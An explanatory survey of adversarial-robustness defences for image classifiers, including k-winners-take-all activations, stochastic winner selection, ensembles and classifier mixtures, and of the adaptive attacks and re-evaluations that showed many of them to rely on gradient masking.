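A k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) activation is designed to disturb an attacker's gradient, which rounding does only as a side effect. It makes the network's output jump after tiny changes to the image, so the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of a larger change. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) proposed it as a defence in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*. Earlier work had suggested that an accurate network will always have adversarial examples, so they tried to make these examples hard to find instead of removing them. In their tests, k-WTA made every network more robust. A later attack that averaged over the jumps reduced the accuracy of two of their networks to almost zero.

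### How k-WTA works

A k-WTA activation looks at all N outputs of a layer, keeps the k largest unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Because layers differ in size, the developer does not choose k directly but sets a sparsity ratio γ between 0 and 1. Each layer then uses

k = γ · N, rounded down.

A convolutional layer with 64 channels of 32 by 32 values has 65,536 outputs. At a ratio of 0.1, k-WTA keeps the 6,553 largest, whichever channels and positions they come from. Xiao and colleagues also tried picking winners within each channel, but treating the layer as one long list worked better. Finding the k largest values takes time proportional to the number of outputs, as applying ReLU does, so replacing ReLU with k-WTA adds little computation.

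ReLU is the usual activation function. Two other functions also pick winners, but within small groups. Here is what each does to the outputs 2.00, 1.01, 1.00 and −0.50, with groups of two:

| Activation | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Keep every positive value | 2.00, 1.01, 1.00, 0 |
| Max-pooling | Pass on only the largest value in each group | 2.00, 1.00 |
| Local winner-take-all | Keep the largest value in each group, set the others to zero | 2.00, 0, 1.00, 0 |
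| k-WTA with k = 2 | Keep the two largest values in the layer | 2.00, 1.01, 0, 0 |

ReLU and max-pooling are continuous, so a small enough change in their input always causes a small change in their output. When ReLU switches a value on, that value starts from zero. Local winner-take-all and k-WTA are discontinuous because they switch a value on at its full size and switch another off at the same time.

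In a simple example, a layer has three outputs, 2.00, 1.01 and 1.00, and the next layer multiplies them by 1, 3 and −3 and adds the products. With k = 2, k-WTA keeps the first two outputs, and the sum is 2.00 + 3.03 = 5.03. If the third output rises by 0.02, to 1.02, k-WTA keeps it instead of the second, and the sum becomes 2.00 − 3.06 = −1.06. With ReLU, the same change moves the sum only from 2.03 to 1.97.

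The size of the jump depends on how much the two weights differ and how large the two outputs are when they swap places. A lower sparsity ratio keeps fewer outputs, so the outputs that swap are larger and the jump is bigger.

Before the swap, k-WTA discards the third output, so the derivative of the sum with respect to that output is zero. An attacker therefore can't tell from the gradient that raising that output by just over 0.01 would lower the sum by six.

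### The case for k-WTA

As long as the winners in every layer stay the same, a k-WTA network is a linear function of the image. A ReLU network is also piecewise linear, but its pieces meet at their edges, whereas the output of a k-WTA network jumps when the winners change. Xiao and colleagues argued that these jumps are dense as the image changes, which stops the attacker, and sparse as the weights change, which lets training proceed. They supported each claim with a theorem.

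The theorem about images concerns a single layer with m inputs and random weights. It considers changes in the direction of the input, because making every input larger by the same factor leaves the winners as they were. Let β be the smallest change that matters, measured as the squared length of the change divided by the squared length of the input. If the number of outputs is at least of the order of

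(m/γβ) · log(m/γβ),

then every change of at least that size almost certainly alters the set of winners. The wider the layer, the smaller the change that triggers a jump.

The theorem requires very wide layers. For 3,072 inputs, a ratio of 0.1 and a change a tenth as long as the image (β = 0.01), the formula gives about 46 million outputs if the unstated constant is 1, 700 times as many as in the convolutional layer above. The theorem therefore explains why width helps, but the evidence that practical networks have such frequent jumps comes from measurements.

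According to the theorem about training, a wide enough layer almost certainly gives any two training images completely separate winners, if no two images point in the same direction. Training could then adjust the weights for one image without disturbing another. This case is idealised, because at a ratio of 0.1 each image uses a tenth of the outputs, so at most ten images can have completely separate winners. For the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10, the ratio would have to be 0.00002 or less. Xiao and colleagues accept that the sets of winners overlap in practice, but found that they are only weakly related, so a weight update changes the winners for few images. The training loss is also a sum over many images, so a jump in the loss for one image barely changes the total.

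They expected k-WTA to withstand BPDA, which replaces a troublesome step with a smooth one when computing the gradient. They knew of no smooth function that approximates k-WTA well. Even if one existed, the attacker would have to use it in every layer, and the errors would build up.

Training needs a special method only when the ratio is below about 0.2. At low ratios, each image uses only a small part of the network, and training converges slowly. Xiao and colleagues therefore started with a higher ratio and lowered it gradually, training for two passes through the data after each reduction.

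### The original results

Xiao and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. They used several white-box attacks, including PGD, and also tried adversarial examples made on a separate VGG-19 network. The last column gives the lowest accuracy under any of these attacks, and the k-WTA networks have a ratio of 0.1:

| Training | Activation | Clean accuracy | Transferred attack | Lowest accuracy |
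|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ReLU | 92.9% | 18.9% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | k-WTA | 89.3% | 62.6% | 13.1% |
| PGD training | ReLU | 83.5% | 71.0% | 43.6% |
| PGD training | k-WTA | 78.9% | 73.4% | 50.7% |
| TRADES | ReLU | 79.7% | 70.6% | 49.8% |
| TRADES | k-WTA | 76.6% | 72.3% | 55.0% |

k-WTA appeared to add between 5 and 13 points of robust accuracy, at a cost of three to five points of clean accuracy. The best ratio was about 0.1. Lowering it from 0.2 to that level raised accuracy under PGD and hardly affected clean accuracy, but below it both fell sharply. The theory gives a reason for the peak: a lower ratio makes each jump larger but also makes jumps rarer, which leaves the attacker longer stretches of usable gradient.

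Masked gradients often make a network look weaker under transferred attacks than under white-box ones. Xiao and colleagues did not find this pattern, even with what they regarded as the strongest black-box attack, in which they made the adversarial examples on an independently trained copy of the same network.

### How averaging defeated it

Tramèr and colleagues chose k-WTA for re-evaluation because its designers deliberately masked the gradient. If the defence had withstood their attacks, it would have contradicted the common view that masking cannot make a network robust.

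They did not consider a transferred attack a demanding test. Two networks with the same design can differ greatly internally if they are trained from different random weights, so an attack on one may miss the weaknesses of the other. Xiao and colleagues had not tried any attack that queries the defended network for its scores or labels. Their white-box attacks took only 20 to 40 steps and did not restart from other points.

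Running PGD for 400 steps did not solve the problem. The loss fluctuated without rising steadily, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. Tramèr and colleagues then plotted the correct class's lead over the others as an image moved in a random direction. The lead stayed almost constant between jumps to new levels, all within a change of 0.1% of the pixel range. The gradient describes only the flat stretch on which the image lies, and a normal PGD step of 2/255 is about eight times as large as the entire range plotted.

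Their successful attack estimated the average slope over a wider area. At each step it added random noise to the image 20,000 times, with a standard deviation of 8/255, using each noise pattern once as it was and once with its sign reversed. The published formula averages the gradients at these points, but the text also describes estimating the slope from differences in the loss, which takes the jumps into account directly. After 100 steps, or about two million evaluations per image, accuracy had fallen from 13.1% to 0% for the ordinary k-WTA network and from 50.7% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

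The three-output layer shows why averaging helps. If the attacker adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the third output and averages the next layer's sum over many draws, the third output wins in 42% of draws and the average sum is about 2.4. If the attacker then raises that output by 0.02, it wins in 58% of draws and the average drops to about 1.4. The sum still jumps within each draw, but the average falls smoothly, so the attacker can see which direction to move in. Averaging the gradients also works here. The derivative is −3 when the third output wins and zero otherwise, so its average is about −1.3, which has the right sign.

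This attack treated the whole network as one function, so it did not need a smooth replacement for k-WTA in every layer. Tramèr and colleagues left others to try two ideas that would take less computation: finding a smooth approximation of k-WTA, or attacking a copy of the network with a higher sparsity ratio, whose output jumps less, and transferring the resulting adversarial examples to the original. A similar transfer had already worked against a defence that switches off activations at random.

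### Why adversarial training became worse

With ReLU, PGD training gave a ResNet-18 about 44% robust accuracy in the original tests. The same training with k-WTA left it with 0.16%, so the activation removed nearly all the robustness that adversarial training normally provides.

Adversarial training works only if the attack used during training finds perturbations that raise the loss. In a k-WTA network, the gradient PGD follows holds only over a distance much shorter than its first step, so many of its perturbations are little better than random noise. Training on these weak examples lowers the loss, but the dangerous perturbations never enter the training data. PGD also misses them during testing, so the measured robustness is misleadingly high. Tramèr and colleagues found weak training attacks to be a problem in two more of the thirteen defences they evaluated, and thermometer encoding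 had reduced the benefit of adversarial training in the same way.

They also suspected that the jumps create new adversarial examples. An image that a ReLU network classifies confidently may lie close to a jump beyond which a k-WTA network gives the wrong answer.

A developer could in principle train against the averaged attack, but with 20,000 noisy copies per step, a ten-step attack requires 200,000 network evaluations per image in each pass through the data, compared with ten for ordinary PGD.

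### Tests on other k-WTA networks

RobustBench lists a different k-WTA network, a DenseNet-121 with 79.28% clean accuracy and 7.40% robust accuracy. It ranks near the bottom of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, far below networks that use one-step adversarial training and ordinary activations.

Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, asked whether defences that fail against white-box attacks still help against someone who cannot see the weights. Their attacker has some of the original training images and can ask the defended network for labels:

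1. The attacker discards the original labels and has the defended network label the images.
2. The attacker trains a substitute network on these labels.
3. The attacker makes altered copies of the images, has the defended network label those too, and trains the substitute again. This repeats four times.
4. The attacker runs a white-box attack on the substitute and submits the results to the defended network.

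They compared an undefended ResNet-56 with a k-WTA version, both without adversarial training. The figures are the shares of altered CIFAR-10 images that each network classified correctly when the attack was MIM, a form of PGD that carries over part of each step into the next:

| Training images the attacker has | Undefended | k-WTA |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.3% | 77.5% |
| 25% | 59.7% | 33.9% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 18.5% |
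| 75% | 39.2% | 14.9% |
| 100% | 25.9% | 13.5% |

Mahmood and colleagues attribute the worse results to the k-WTA network's lower clean accuracy, which they say was due to differences between the two software libraries they used. The lower accuracy can hardly be the full explanation, because the networks differed by only five points in clean accuracy but by up to 26 under attack. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, the two networks were much closer.

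When the attacker could not query the defended network and trained the substitute on the original labels, k-WTA scored 38.5% and the undefended network 38.4%. The large advantage that Xiao and colleagues measured against transferred examples therefore did not reappear with a different architecture and substitute.

### MeanSparse

MeanSparse, the addition that seemed to set a record on the WideResNet-94-16, replaces an internal feature's value with the feature's mean if the value falls within a small band around that mean, and leaves other values unchanged. If the mean is 0.50 and the band extends 0.10 to either side, 0.55 becomes 0.50 but 0.65 stays the same. The output is constant inside the band, so the derivative is zero and PGD receives no gradient through that feature.

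RobustBench lists two networks with this addition. Its maintainers report AutoAttack's result and then the result of gradient attacks that use BPDA to get past the flat band:

| Base network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

The second network shows the same reversal as the WideResNet-94-16 and ends 2.1 points below its base. Clean accuracy hardly changed. MeanSparse does far less harm than k-WTA because the base network had learned to resist attacks before MeanSparse masked its gradient.

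### Choosing the winner at random

Researchers first used local winner-take-all to stop networks from forgetting old tasks when they learned new ones. Xiao and colleagues found it less robust than k-WTA, although their attacks were too weak to establish this. *Local Competition and Stochasticity for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (Panousis, Chatzis and colleagues, 2021) turned it into a defence by choosing the winners at random. Later that year, *Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness* (Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis, 2021) combined the random version with PGD training.

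Each layer consists of small groups of units. To process an image, a group takes three steps:

1. Every unit computes its usual weighted sum of the inputs.
2. A softmax function turns the sums into probabilities. For two units with sums of 2.0 and 1.0, these are 73% and 27%.
3. The program draws one unit at random with these probabilities. That unit passes on its sum, and the others output zero.

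The same image can therefore take a different route through the network each time. During training, the program replaces the all-or-nothing draw with a smooth approximation so that it can compute gradients. It also adds a loss term that pulls the probabilities towards equality.

Panousis and colleagues trained 34-layer WideResNets of three widths on CIFAR-10, without extra images. They ran AutoAttack in its standard form, then ran its two versions of PGD with the gradient averaged over 20 random draws at every step. The last column gives the lower of those two results:

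| Width factor | Clean accuracy | Standard AutoAttack | PGD with averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.00% | 74.71% | 76.15% |
| 5 | 91.88% | 81.22% | 77.65% |
| 10 | 92.26% | 82.60% | 79.00% |

Taken at face value, these are the best results on CIFAR-10 by a wide margin. Even with averaged gradients, the largest network is five points ahead of WideResNet-94-16, the leading model on RobustBench. That model has about eight times as many parameters and was trained on 300 million synthetic images. Clean accuracy was also seven points higher than for a ReLU network of the same size, whereas most methods that improve robustness reduce clean accuracy.

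There are several reasons to doubt that these networks are robust. Panousis and colleagues say that the random routes obstruct the attacker, which is as true of gradient masking as of robustness. In the smallest network, the attack that averaged over the randomness did less damage than the one that ignored it. This may be because standard AutoAttack runs the network thousands of times per image, and some runs produce a wrong answer by chance.

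The averaged test also used only 20 draws, which reduce the random error in a gradient to about 22% of that in a single draw. Using 20,000 would reduce it to 0.7%. The test left out FAB and Square Attack, the other two parts of AutoAttack. A more demanding test would increase the number of draws until the result stopped changing and include a query-based attack that also averages. It could also replace each random draw with its probability-weighted average, giving the attacker a smooth substitute for the network.

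The network is not on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, whose rules generally exclude classifiers that can give different answers for the same image. All the figures above come from the designers, so readers should look for an independent adaptive evaluation before relying on them.

### Rescaling activations

Newer designs try to favour some activations over others without hiding the gradient. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) replace the hard selection of k-WTA with a smooth one, citing k-WTA's failure as the reason. Their module, A3, usually sits after the last block of the network.

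A3 first computes a mask, a number close to 0 or 1 for each channel, from the channels' average values, some learned weights and random noise. It then adds up the absolute activations in all channels, which gives s₁, and in the masked channels alone, which gives s₂. The scaling factor is

f = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁).

If s₁ is 1,000 and s₂ is 100, f is 0.67. In attenuation mode, A3 multiplies the channels with a mask value of 1 by 1 − f, here 0.33, and the others by f. In amplification mode, it multiplies the first group by 1 + f and the others by 2 − f, so every activation grows.

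The classifier uses only attenuation after training. During training, it runs in both modes, and two extra loss terms use the amplified version as a negative example. The first penalises the network if the attenuated version has a higher loss than the amplified version on an attacked image. The second pulls the attenuated scores for the original and attacked images together and pushes them away from the amplified scores.

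Gonçalves and colleagues tested A3 with standard attacks at 8/255, including PGD and AutoAttack. These are their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 with PGD training. CAS and CIFS are older modules that suppress channels they identify as unreliable:

| Network | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training alone | 85.04% | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| With CAS | 82.45% | 50.02% | 43.40% |
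| With CIFS | 80.62% | 51.30% | 43.65% |
| With A3 | 84.37% | 58.66% | 47.28% |
| With A3, using a hard mask | 83.93% | 52.23% | 46.83% |
| With A3, switched off after training | 85.11% | 51.56% | 46.72% |

CAS and CIFS improved accuracy under PGD but lowered it under AutoAttack. A3 improved accuracy by 9.5 points under PGD and 3.0 points under AutoAttack, but the gap between the two accuracies grew from about 5 points to 11. A gap this large suggests that part of the improvement under PGD comes from a gradient that is harder for the attack to follow.

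The last two rows support this reading. With a hard mask of zeros and ones, A3 lost more than six points under PGD but less than half a point under AutoAttack. When Gonçalves and colleagues trained the network with A3 and then switched the module off, the network kept 2.4 of the 3.0 points it had gained under AutoAttack. Most of the gain under AutoAttack, the more reliable test, therefore seems to come from the extra loss terms in training, and little from rescaling the activations during classification.

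On a WideResNet-34-10, A3 raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.18% to 51.62%. An attack designed for A3 might reduce this gain. It would have to average over the mask's random noise if that noise stays on during classification. It could also use the gradient of the network with A3 switched off, since switching it off leaves all the other weights unchanged.

### Smooth activation functions

An activation function can also change shape without introducing jumps, flat bands or randomness. PSSiLU is a smooth function whose shape the network adjusts during training. RobustBench lists a WideResNet-28-10 that uses PSSiLU and was trained on about 6 million synthetic images. Its robust accuracy is 61.55%, and the leaderboard lists no attack more effective against it than AutoAttack.

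Networks of the same design with ordinary activations reach 60.73% with 1 million synthetic images and 63.38% with 100 million. The three networks also differ in how they were trained, so the list cannot show whether PSSiLU contributed anything. Any effect it had is small compared with that of more and better training data.

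## Combining several defences

Adversarial training, extra data and larger networks keep most of their separate benefits when combined. Other defences have usually added little protection against attacks on the complete system, and some have made an adversarially trained network easier to fool.

### Measures that add up

Rebuffi and colleagues raised the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 by 8.7 points when they added 500,000 extra photographs to its training data. The much larger WideResNet-70-16 also gained 8.7 points, from 57.14% without extra photographs to 65.87% with them, according to RobustBench. Its robust accuracy was about 2.7 points higher than the smaller network's in both cases.

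The gains add up because each measure addresses a different problem. Adversarial training lowers the worst-case loss, but only on the training images. More training images help lower it on new images too, and a larger network can fit a boundary that stays far from all of them, but neither can replace adversarial training. The scaling formula of Bartoldson and colleagues also has separate terms for network size and the number of images.

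None of these measures hides the gradient. PGD can therefore still find damaging perturbations during training, and a tester can still find them afterwards.

### Additions that spoil the training attack

If an added component stops PGD from finding strong perturbations, the network trains on ones that are too weak. K-winners-take-all activations reduced an adversarially trained network to 0.16% robust accuracy in this way. ME-Net, another defence that Tramèr and colleagues re-evaluated, has a milder form of the same problem. It deletes pixels at random, reconstructs the image from the rest and classifies the result. When its designers combined ME-Net with adversarial training, they measured 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with their own attack.

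That attack used BPDA to get past the reconstruction, but it computed each gradient for a single random choice of deleted pixels. Averaging the gradient over 40 choices reduced accuracy to 32%. The same ResNet-18 design keeps more than 40% accuracy with adversarial training alone, so adding ME-Net lowered accuracy by at least eight percentage points. The attack used in training also relied on one random choice per step, which probably explains the drop.

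Without adversarial training, ME-Net's accuracy fell from 35% to 15%. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the deletion and reconstruction steps and attacked the bare network, they could not reduce its accuracy below 10%. Most of the remaining robustness therefore seems to come from training on damaged pictures, and little from processing each picture before classification.

Adding a defence to a network can raise its score on a robustness test without making it more robust. RobustBench lists a WideResNet-70-16 with a neural ODE block, which computes its output by solving a differential equation. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.28%, compared with 66.56% for the network it was built on. Adversarial examples made on that original network lowered the modified network's accuracy to 64.20%, so an apparent gain of nearly five points became a loss of more than two. MeanSparse showed the same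 reversal.

### Weak defences do not make a strong one

If three defences each stopped half of all attacks and failed independently, only one attack in eight would get past all three. He, Wei and colleagues tested this hope in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), using three combinations:

- Feature squeezing runs a network on the original image, a version with fewer colour levels and a smoothed version. It rejects the image if the answers differ too much.
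- An ensemble of specialists adds 20 networks, each trained on only some of the classes, to one general classifier. Disagreement lowers the ensemble's confidence, which serves as a warning.
- Three separately designed detectors examine each image, and the system rejects it if any of them raises an alarm.

He and colleagues knew how each combination worked and looked for the smallest L2 change that would defeat it. They succeeded on every image they tried, from samples of 100. These are the average changes they needed:

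| Combination | Dataset | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Specialists | MNIST | 3.65 | 3.87 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The specialists' figures are higher because the attack had to produce a chosen wrong digit with very high confidence. An L2 change of 0.18, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by less than one of its 256 levels.

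Colour reduction accounted for most of the effect of feature squeezing. On MNIST, an attacker had to change an image by 3.86 to defeat colour reduction alone, but by only 1.29 to defeat smoothing with the designers' preferred filter, which is less than was needed with no defence. On CIFAR-10, colour reduction alone appeared to require a change of 0.95, more than the whole combination. This figure almost certainly overstates its strength, because an image that passes the combined check will normally also fool the network after colour reduction. The search against colour reduction alone was probably less efficient, and a combination can be compared fairly with its parts only if the attacks are equally good.

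To defeat the three detectors, He and colleagues merged them with the classifier into a single network that had an eleventh class, "adversarial". Its score was

(D + 1) × the highest ordinary class score,

where D is the highest detector output and is positive when any detector raises an alarm. If the highest ordinary score is 10 and D is 0.2, the eleventh class scores 12 and the system rejects the image. If D is −0.2, it scores 8 and the image passes. An attacker can then run an ordinary attack on the merged network and aim for any wrong class except the eleventh.

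The detectors did not fail independently either. Examples made to evade one detector also evaded another 18% to 96% of the time, depending on the pair.

Most later ensembles have done no better. EMPIR, which combines three networks of different precision, kept only 1.5% accuracy under attack. In another design, each network makes a yes-or-no decision about the image, and the ensemble compares the string of decisions with a code word for each class, so a few wrong decisions should not matter. Its designers reported 57% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to below 5% by removing a numerically unstable step from the gradient calculation and targeting every wrong class in turn from five starting points.

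Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, agree that most ensembles remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks. They report that improved versions of error-correcting output codes do better than ordinary ensembles, and that adversarial training adapted to these codes helps further.

### Mixup Inference and the missing subtraction

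A combination that includes adversarial training will usually have respectable robust accuracy, even if everything else in it is useless. Mixup Inference is a good example. It blends the input x with other images s₁ to s₁₅ and averages the network's class scores over the blends:

(1/15) Σ z(0.6x + 0.4sₖ).

In the version that Tramèr and colleagues tested, the other images come from classes other than the network's first guess. The designers argued that blending shrinks the attacker's perturbation to 60% of its size and moves the image away from where the perturbation works. But blending also fades the photograph to 60%, so the perturbation is just as large relative to it.

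The designers used an adversarially trained network, which had 42.5% robust accuracy without blending. With blending, accuracy was 63.4% under an attack that ignored the defence and about 57% under their adaptive attack, which made several perturbations separately and averaged them. If one perturbation raises a pixel value by 8/255 and another lowers it by the same amount, the average leaves the pixel unchanged, even if each perturbation was useful by itself.

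Tramèr and colleagues instead sent the gradient through all 15 blends at every step, so that each step improved one shared perturbation. After 50 steps of 1/255, accuracy was 43.9%. This reduced the defence's gain from the claimed 14.5 points to 1.4, although it runs the network 15 times per image. Even 1.4 is probably too high, because they did not repeat the attack from other starting points, and doing so usually lowers accuracy further.

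Adversarial training accounts for nearly all of the final 43.9%, so that figure alone does not show that Mixup Inference is a moderately good defence.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

A more recent combination appeared to do without adversarial training altogether. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, started from a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet and combined three ideas:

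1. The network receives four copies of the image at once, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, each with random noise, shifts and changes of contrast and colour.
2. Small additional classifiers make predictions from the network's intermediate layers. An attack on the final layer often leaves these predictions correct.
3. A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score, and finally takes the third-highest value for each class. One overconfident layer therefore cannot decide the result.

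They also combined three such systems from separate training runs. Under the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences, every addition seemed to help:

| System, without adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Several resolutions | 41.4% | 25.0% |
| With intermediate layers and CrossMax | 53.1% | 46.3% |
| Three such systems combined | 71.9% | 48.2% |

Light adversarial training raised the figures in the last row to 78.1% and 51.3%, compared with 73.71% and 42.67% for the leading RobustBench models. The CIFAR-10 results come from only 128 test images, so sampling error alone is about four percentage points.

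Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first tested the attack itself. They retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original evaluation. It found one only 60% of the time. They went on to strengthen the attack in stages:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
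|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, as in the original evaluation | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Examples made on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and a second one | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average while making the adversarial examples. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had pointed out that the layer supplying the third-highest value changes as an attacker tries to raise that value. They regarded this as an advantage, but it also means the gradient soon stops describing the system. The re-evaluation shows that a network can resist attack poorly even when unlimited attacks on it produce recognisable pictures of the target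 class. This property is typical of robust networks and was part of the reason the defence had looked trustworthy.

The first version of the re-evaluation reported accuracy near zero because of a programming error. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round applied the budget to the previous round's result instead of the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, describes how he found the error, which the testers acknowledged and corrected. The figures above come from the corrected version.

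Fort also reports a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger model, under his own attack at the correct budget. This need not contradict the 13.6%, since the models and attacks differed. Zhang and colleagues trained their models with the released code, without adversarial training, because the best models were not public. Their results therefore do not show how much of its claimed 78% the adversarially trained version would keep. The version they tested scored far below the 44% of the 2017 network by Mądry and colleagues.

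### Mixing a robust and a standard classifier

Other combinations try to recover the clean accuracy that adversarial training gives up. They average the class probabilities of an ordinary network and a robust one:

(1 − α) · p_standard + α · p_robust, with α of at least one half.

Combining a robust network with an ordinary one can work because the robust network tends to be confident when it is right and unsure when it is wrong. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, measured confidence as the gap between a network's two highest class probabilities. For a robust ResNet-18, the average gap was 0.77 on attacked images that it classified correctly and 0.43 on unaltered images that it got wrong. The ordinary network had a gap of 0.99 when it was wrong under attack, so its confidence did not indicate whether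 it was right.

Suppose the robust network's weight in the mixture, α, is 0.6. On an unaltered picture of a cat, the robust network gives 50% to "dog" and 40% to "cat", while the ordinary one gives 98% to "cat". The mixture gives "cat" about 63%, which is correct. Suppose an attacker then alters the picture so that the ordinary network gives 100% to "dog", but the robust network still gives 85% to "cat" and 10% to "dog". The mixture gives "cat" 51% and "dog" 46%, so the attack fails. In general, the ordinary network cannot make the mixture disagree with the robust network if the gap between the robust network's top two probabilities is larger than (1 − α)/α, which is 0.67 here. This protection does not depend on hiding gradients from the attacker.

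Adaptive smoothing adds a small network that sets α for each image. An attacker can try to make this network shift α towards the ordinary classifier, so its designers trained it on attacks that included this aim and tested it against a version of AutoAttack that also included it.

*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) avoids the extra network. It reduces the ordinary classifier's output to the class it chooses and applies a three-parameter formula to the robust classifier's scores, which widens the difference between confident and unsure answers. A short search sets these parameters and α so that about 98.5% of the images the robust classifier gets right under attack keep a large enough gap.

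Both methods combine a ResNet-152 with a robust network trained on 50 million synthetic images. These are the CIFAR-10 results:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-152 | 98.50% | 0.00% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| With adaptive smoothing | 95.23% | 68.06% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| With MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% |

Compared with its robust network alone, MixedNUTS gains 1.9 points of clean accuracy, loses 1.4 points of robust accuracy and needs 25% more computation per image. The trade-off is better on CIFAR-100, where it gains 7.9 points and loses 0.9. The predicted class alone has no useful gradient, so the designers based their attack on a smooth version of the mixture. Square Attack then found no further adversarial examples, which is a good sign, but the robust accuracy of 69.71% is the designers' own measurement.

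Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. If all mistakes are equally harmful, it is worthwhile on CIFAR-10 as long as less than about 59% of the images are attacked, because MixedNUTS then makes fewer mistakes. If a mistake caused by an attacker is 100 times as harmful as any other, the limit falls to 1.4%.

A better single network can also make the trade-off unnecessary. Wu, Song and colleagues' best vision transformer has higher clean and robust accuracy than both mixtures.

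### An order of work

A team combining defences can avoid most of these mistakes by building one strong baseline and testing whether each added defence improves on it.

1. Fix the threat model and the test before training anything. Record the norm, the budget, what the attacker knows, the attack settings and the list of test images. Use the whole test set for final decisions. Near 50% accuracy, the sampling error is about half a point with 10,000 images but five points with 100.
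2. Train a baseline with PGD training or TRADES and no other defence. Record clean accuracy, accuracy under PGD, Square Attack and AutoAttack, and the result for each image. Repeat the training with several random seeds and record how much the scores vary.
3. Spend on data and network size until the gains no longer justify the computation. For each run, record the number and source of the images, the number of parameters, the length of training, the pass with the best robust accuracy, and the computation needed for training and for each prediction. The best affordable network becomes the new baseline.
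4. Add one further measure. Write down what it should improve and how an attacker might get around it. If it involves rounding, randomness or jumps, adapt the attack used in training as well. Give the baseline the same data, training time and number of seeds, and record every setting that still differs.
5. Attack the whole system again. Include an adaptive attack, an attack on a copy with the new part removed or smoothed, and adversarial examples transferred from the baseline. Average over any randomness. Check that the attack can find adversarial examples in a version of the network that is certain to have them. Save the final images, and have a separate program measure their distance from the originals and classify them with the real system. Record accuracy after each attack and the number of images that survive all of them.
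6. Run equally strong attacks on the baseline and subtract its score. Keep the addition only if the difference is clearly larger than the variation between seeds and worth the extra computation. For an addition meant to raise clean accuracy, decide beforehand how much robust accuracy the team will give up for it. Record rejected additions too, with the attack that defeated them, because that attack may work on the next candidate.

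If the team keeps a new defence, the combined system becomes the baseline for testing the next one. The team should also try removing older defences, since the new one may have made one of them redundant.

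## What the strongest defences still do not cover

The best CIFAR-10 result so far comes from the vision transformer trained by Wu, Song and colleagues, with 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% robust accuracy. An attacker who shifts each pixel value by at most 8/255, the usual limit, still succeeds on about a quarter of the images. These figures apply only to small photographs in ten classes and to shifts within that limit. Most changes to those conditions make the results worse.

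### The price in clean accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a mathematical example in which robustness always reduces clean accuracy. Each input belongs to class +1 or −1 and has one feature that equals the correct label 95% of the time and the opposite label otherwise. It also has many faint features, each drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean η for class +1 or −η for class −1.

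With 10,000 faint features and η = 0.03, the sign of any one feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time, and an ordinary learner will rely on it. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move each centre from 0.03 to −0.03, and the same classifier is then right only 0.13% of the time. Reversing the reliable feature would take a change of more than 1, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without this attack.

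Tsipras and colleagues proved that in this task a classifier with an error rate of δ on unaltered examples has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. If it is 99% accurate on unaltered examples, its robust accuracy is at most 19%. The reliable feature is wrong in 5% of examples, so a classifier that makes only 1% errors has to follow the faint features in at least four-fifths of that 5%. An attacker can create the same conflict between features in the other 95% of examples, and the classifier then follows the faint features in at least four-fifths of those too. It is right on at most a fifth of that 95%, which is 19% of all examples. More training data would not raise this limit, because the conflict is part of the task.

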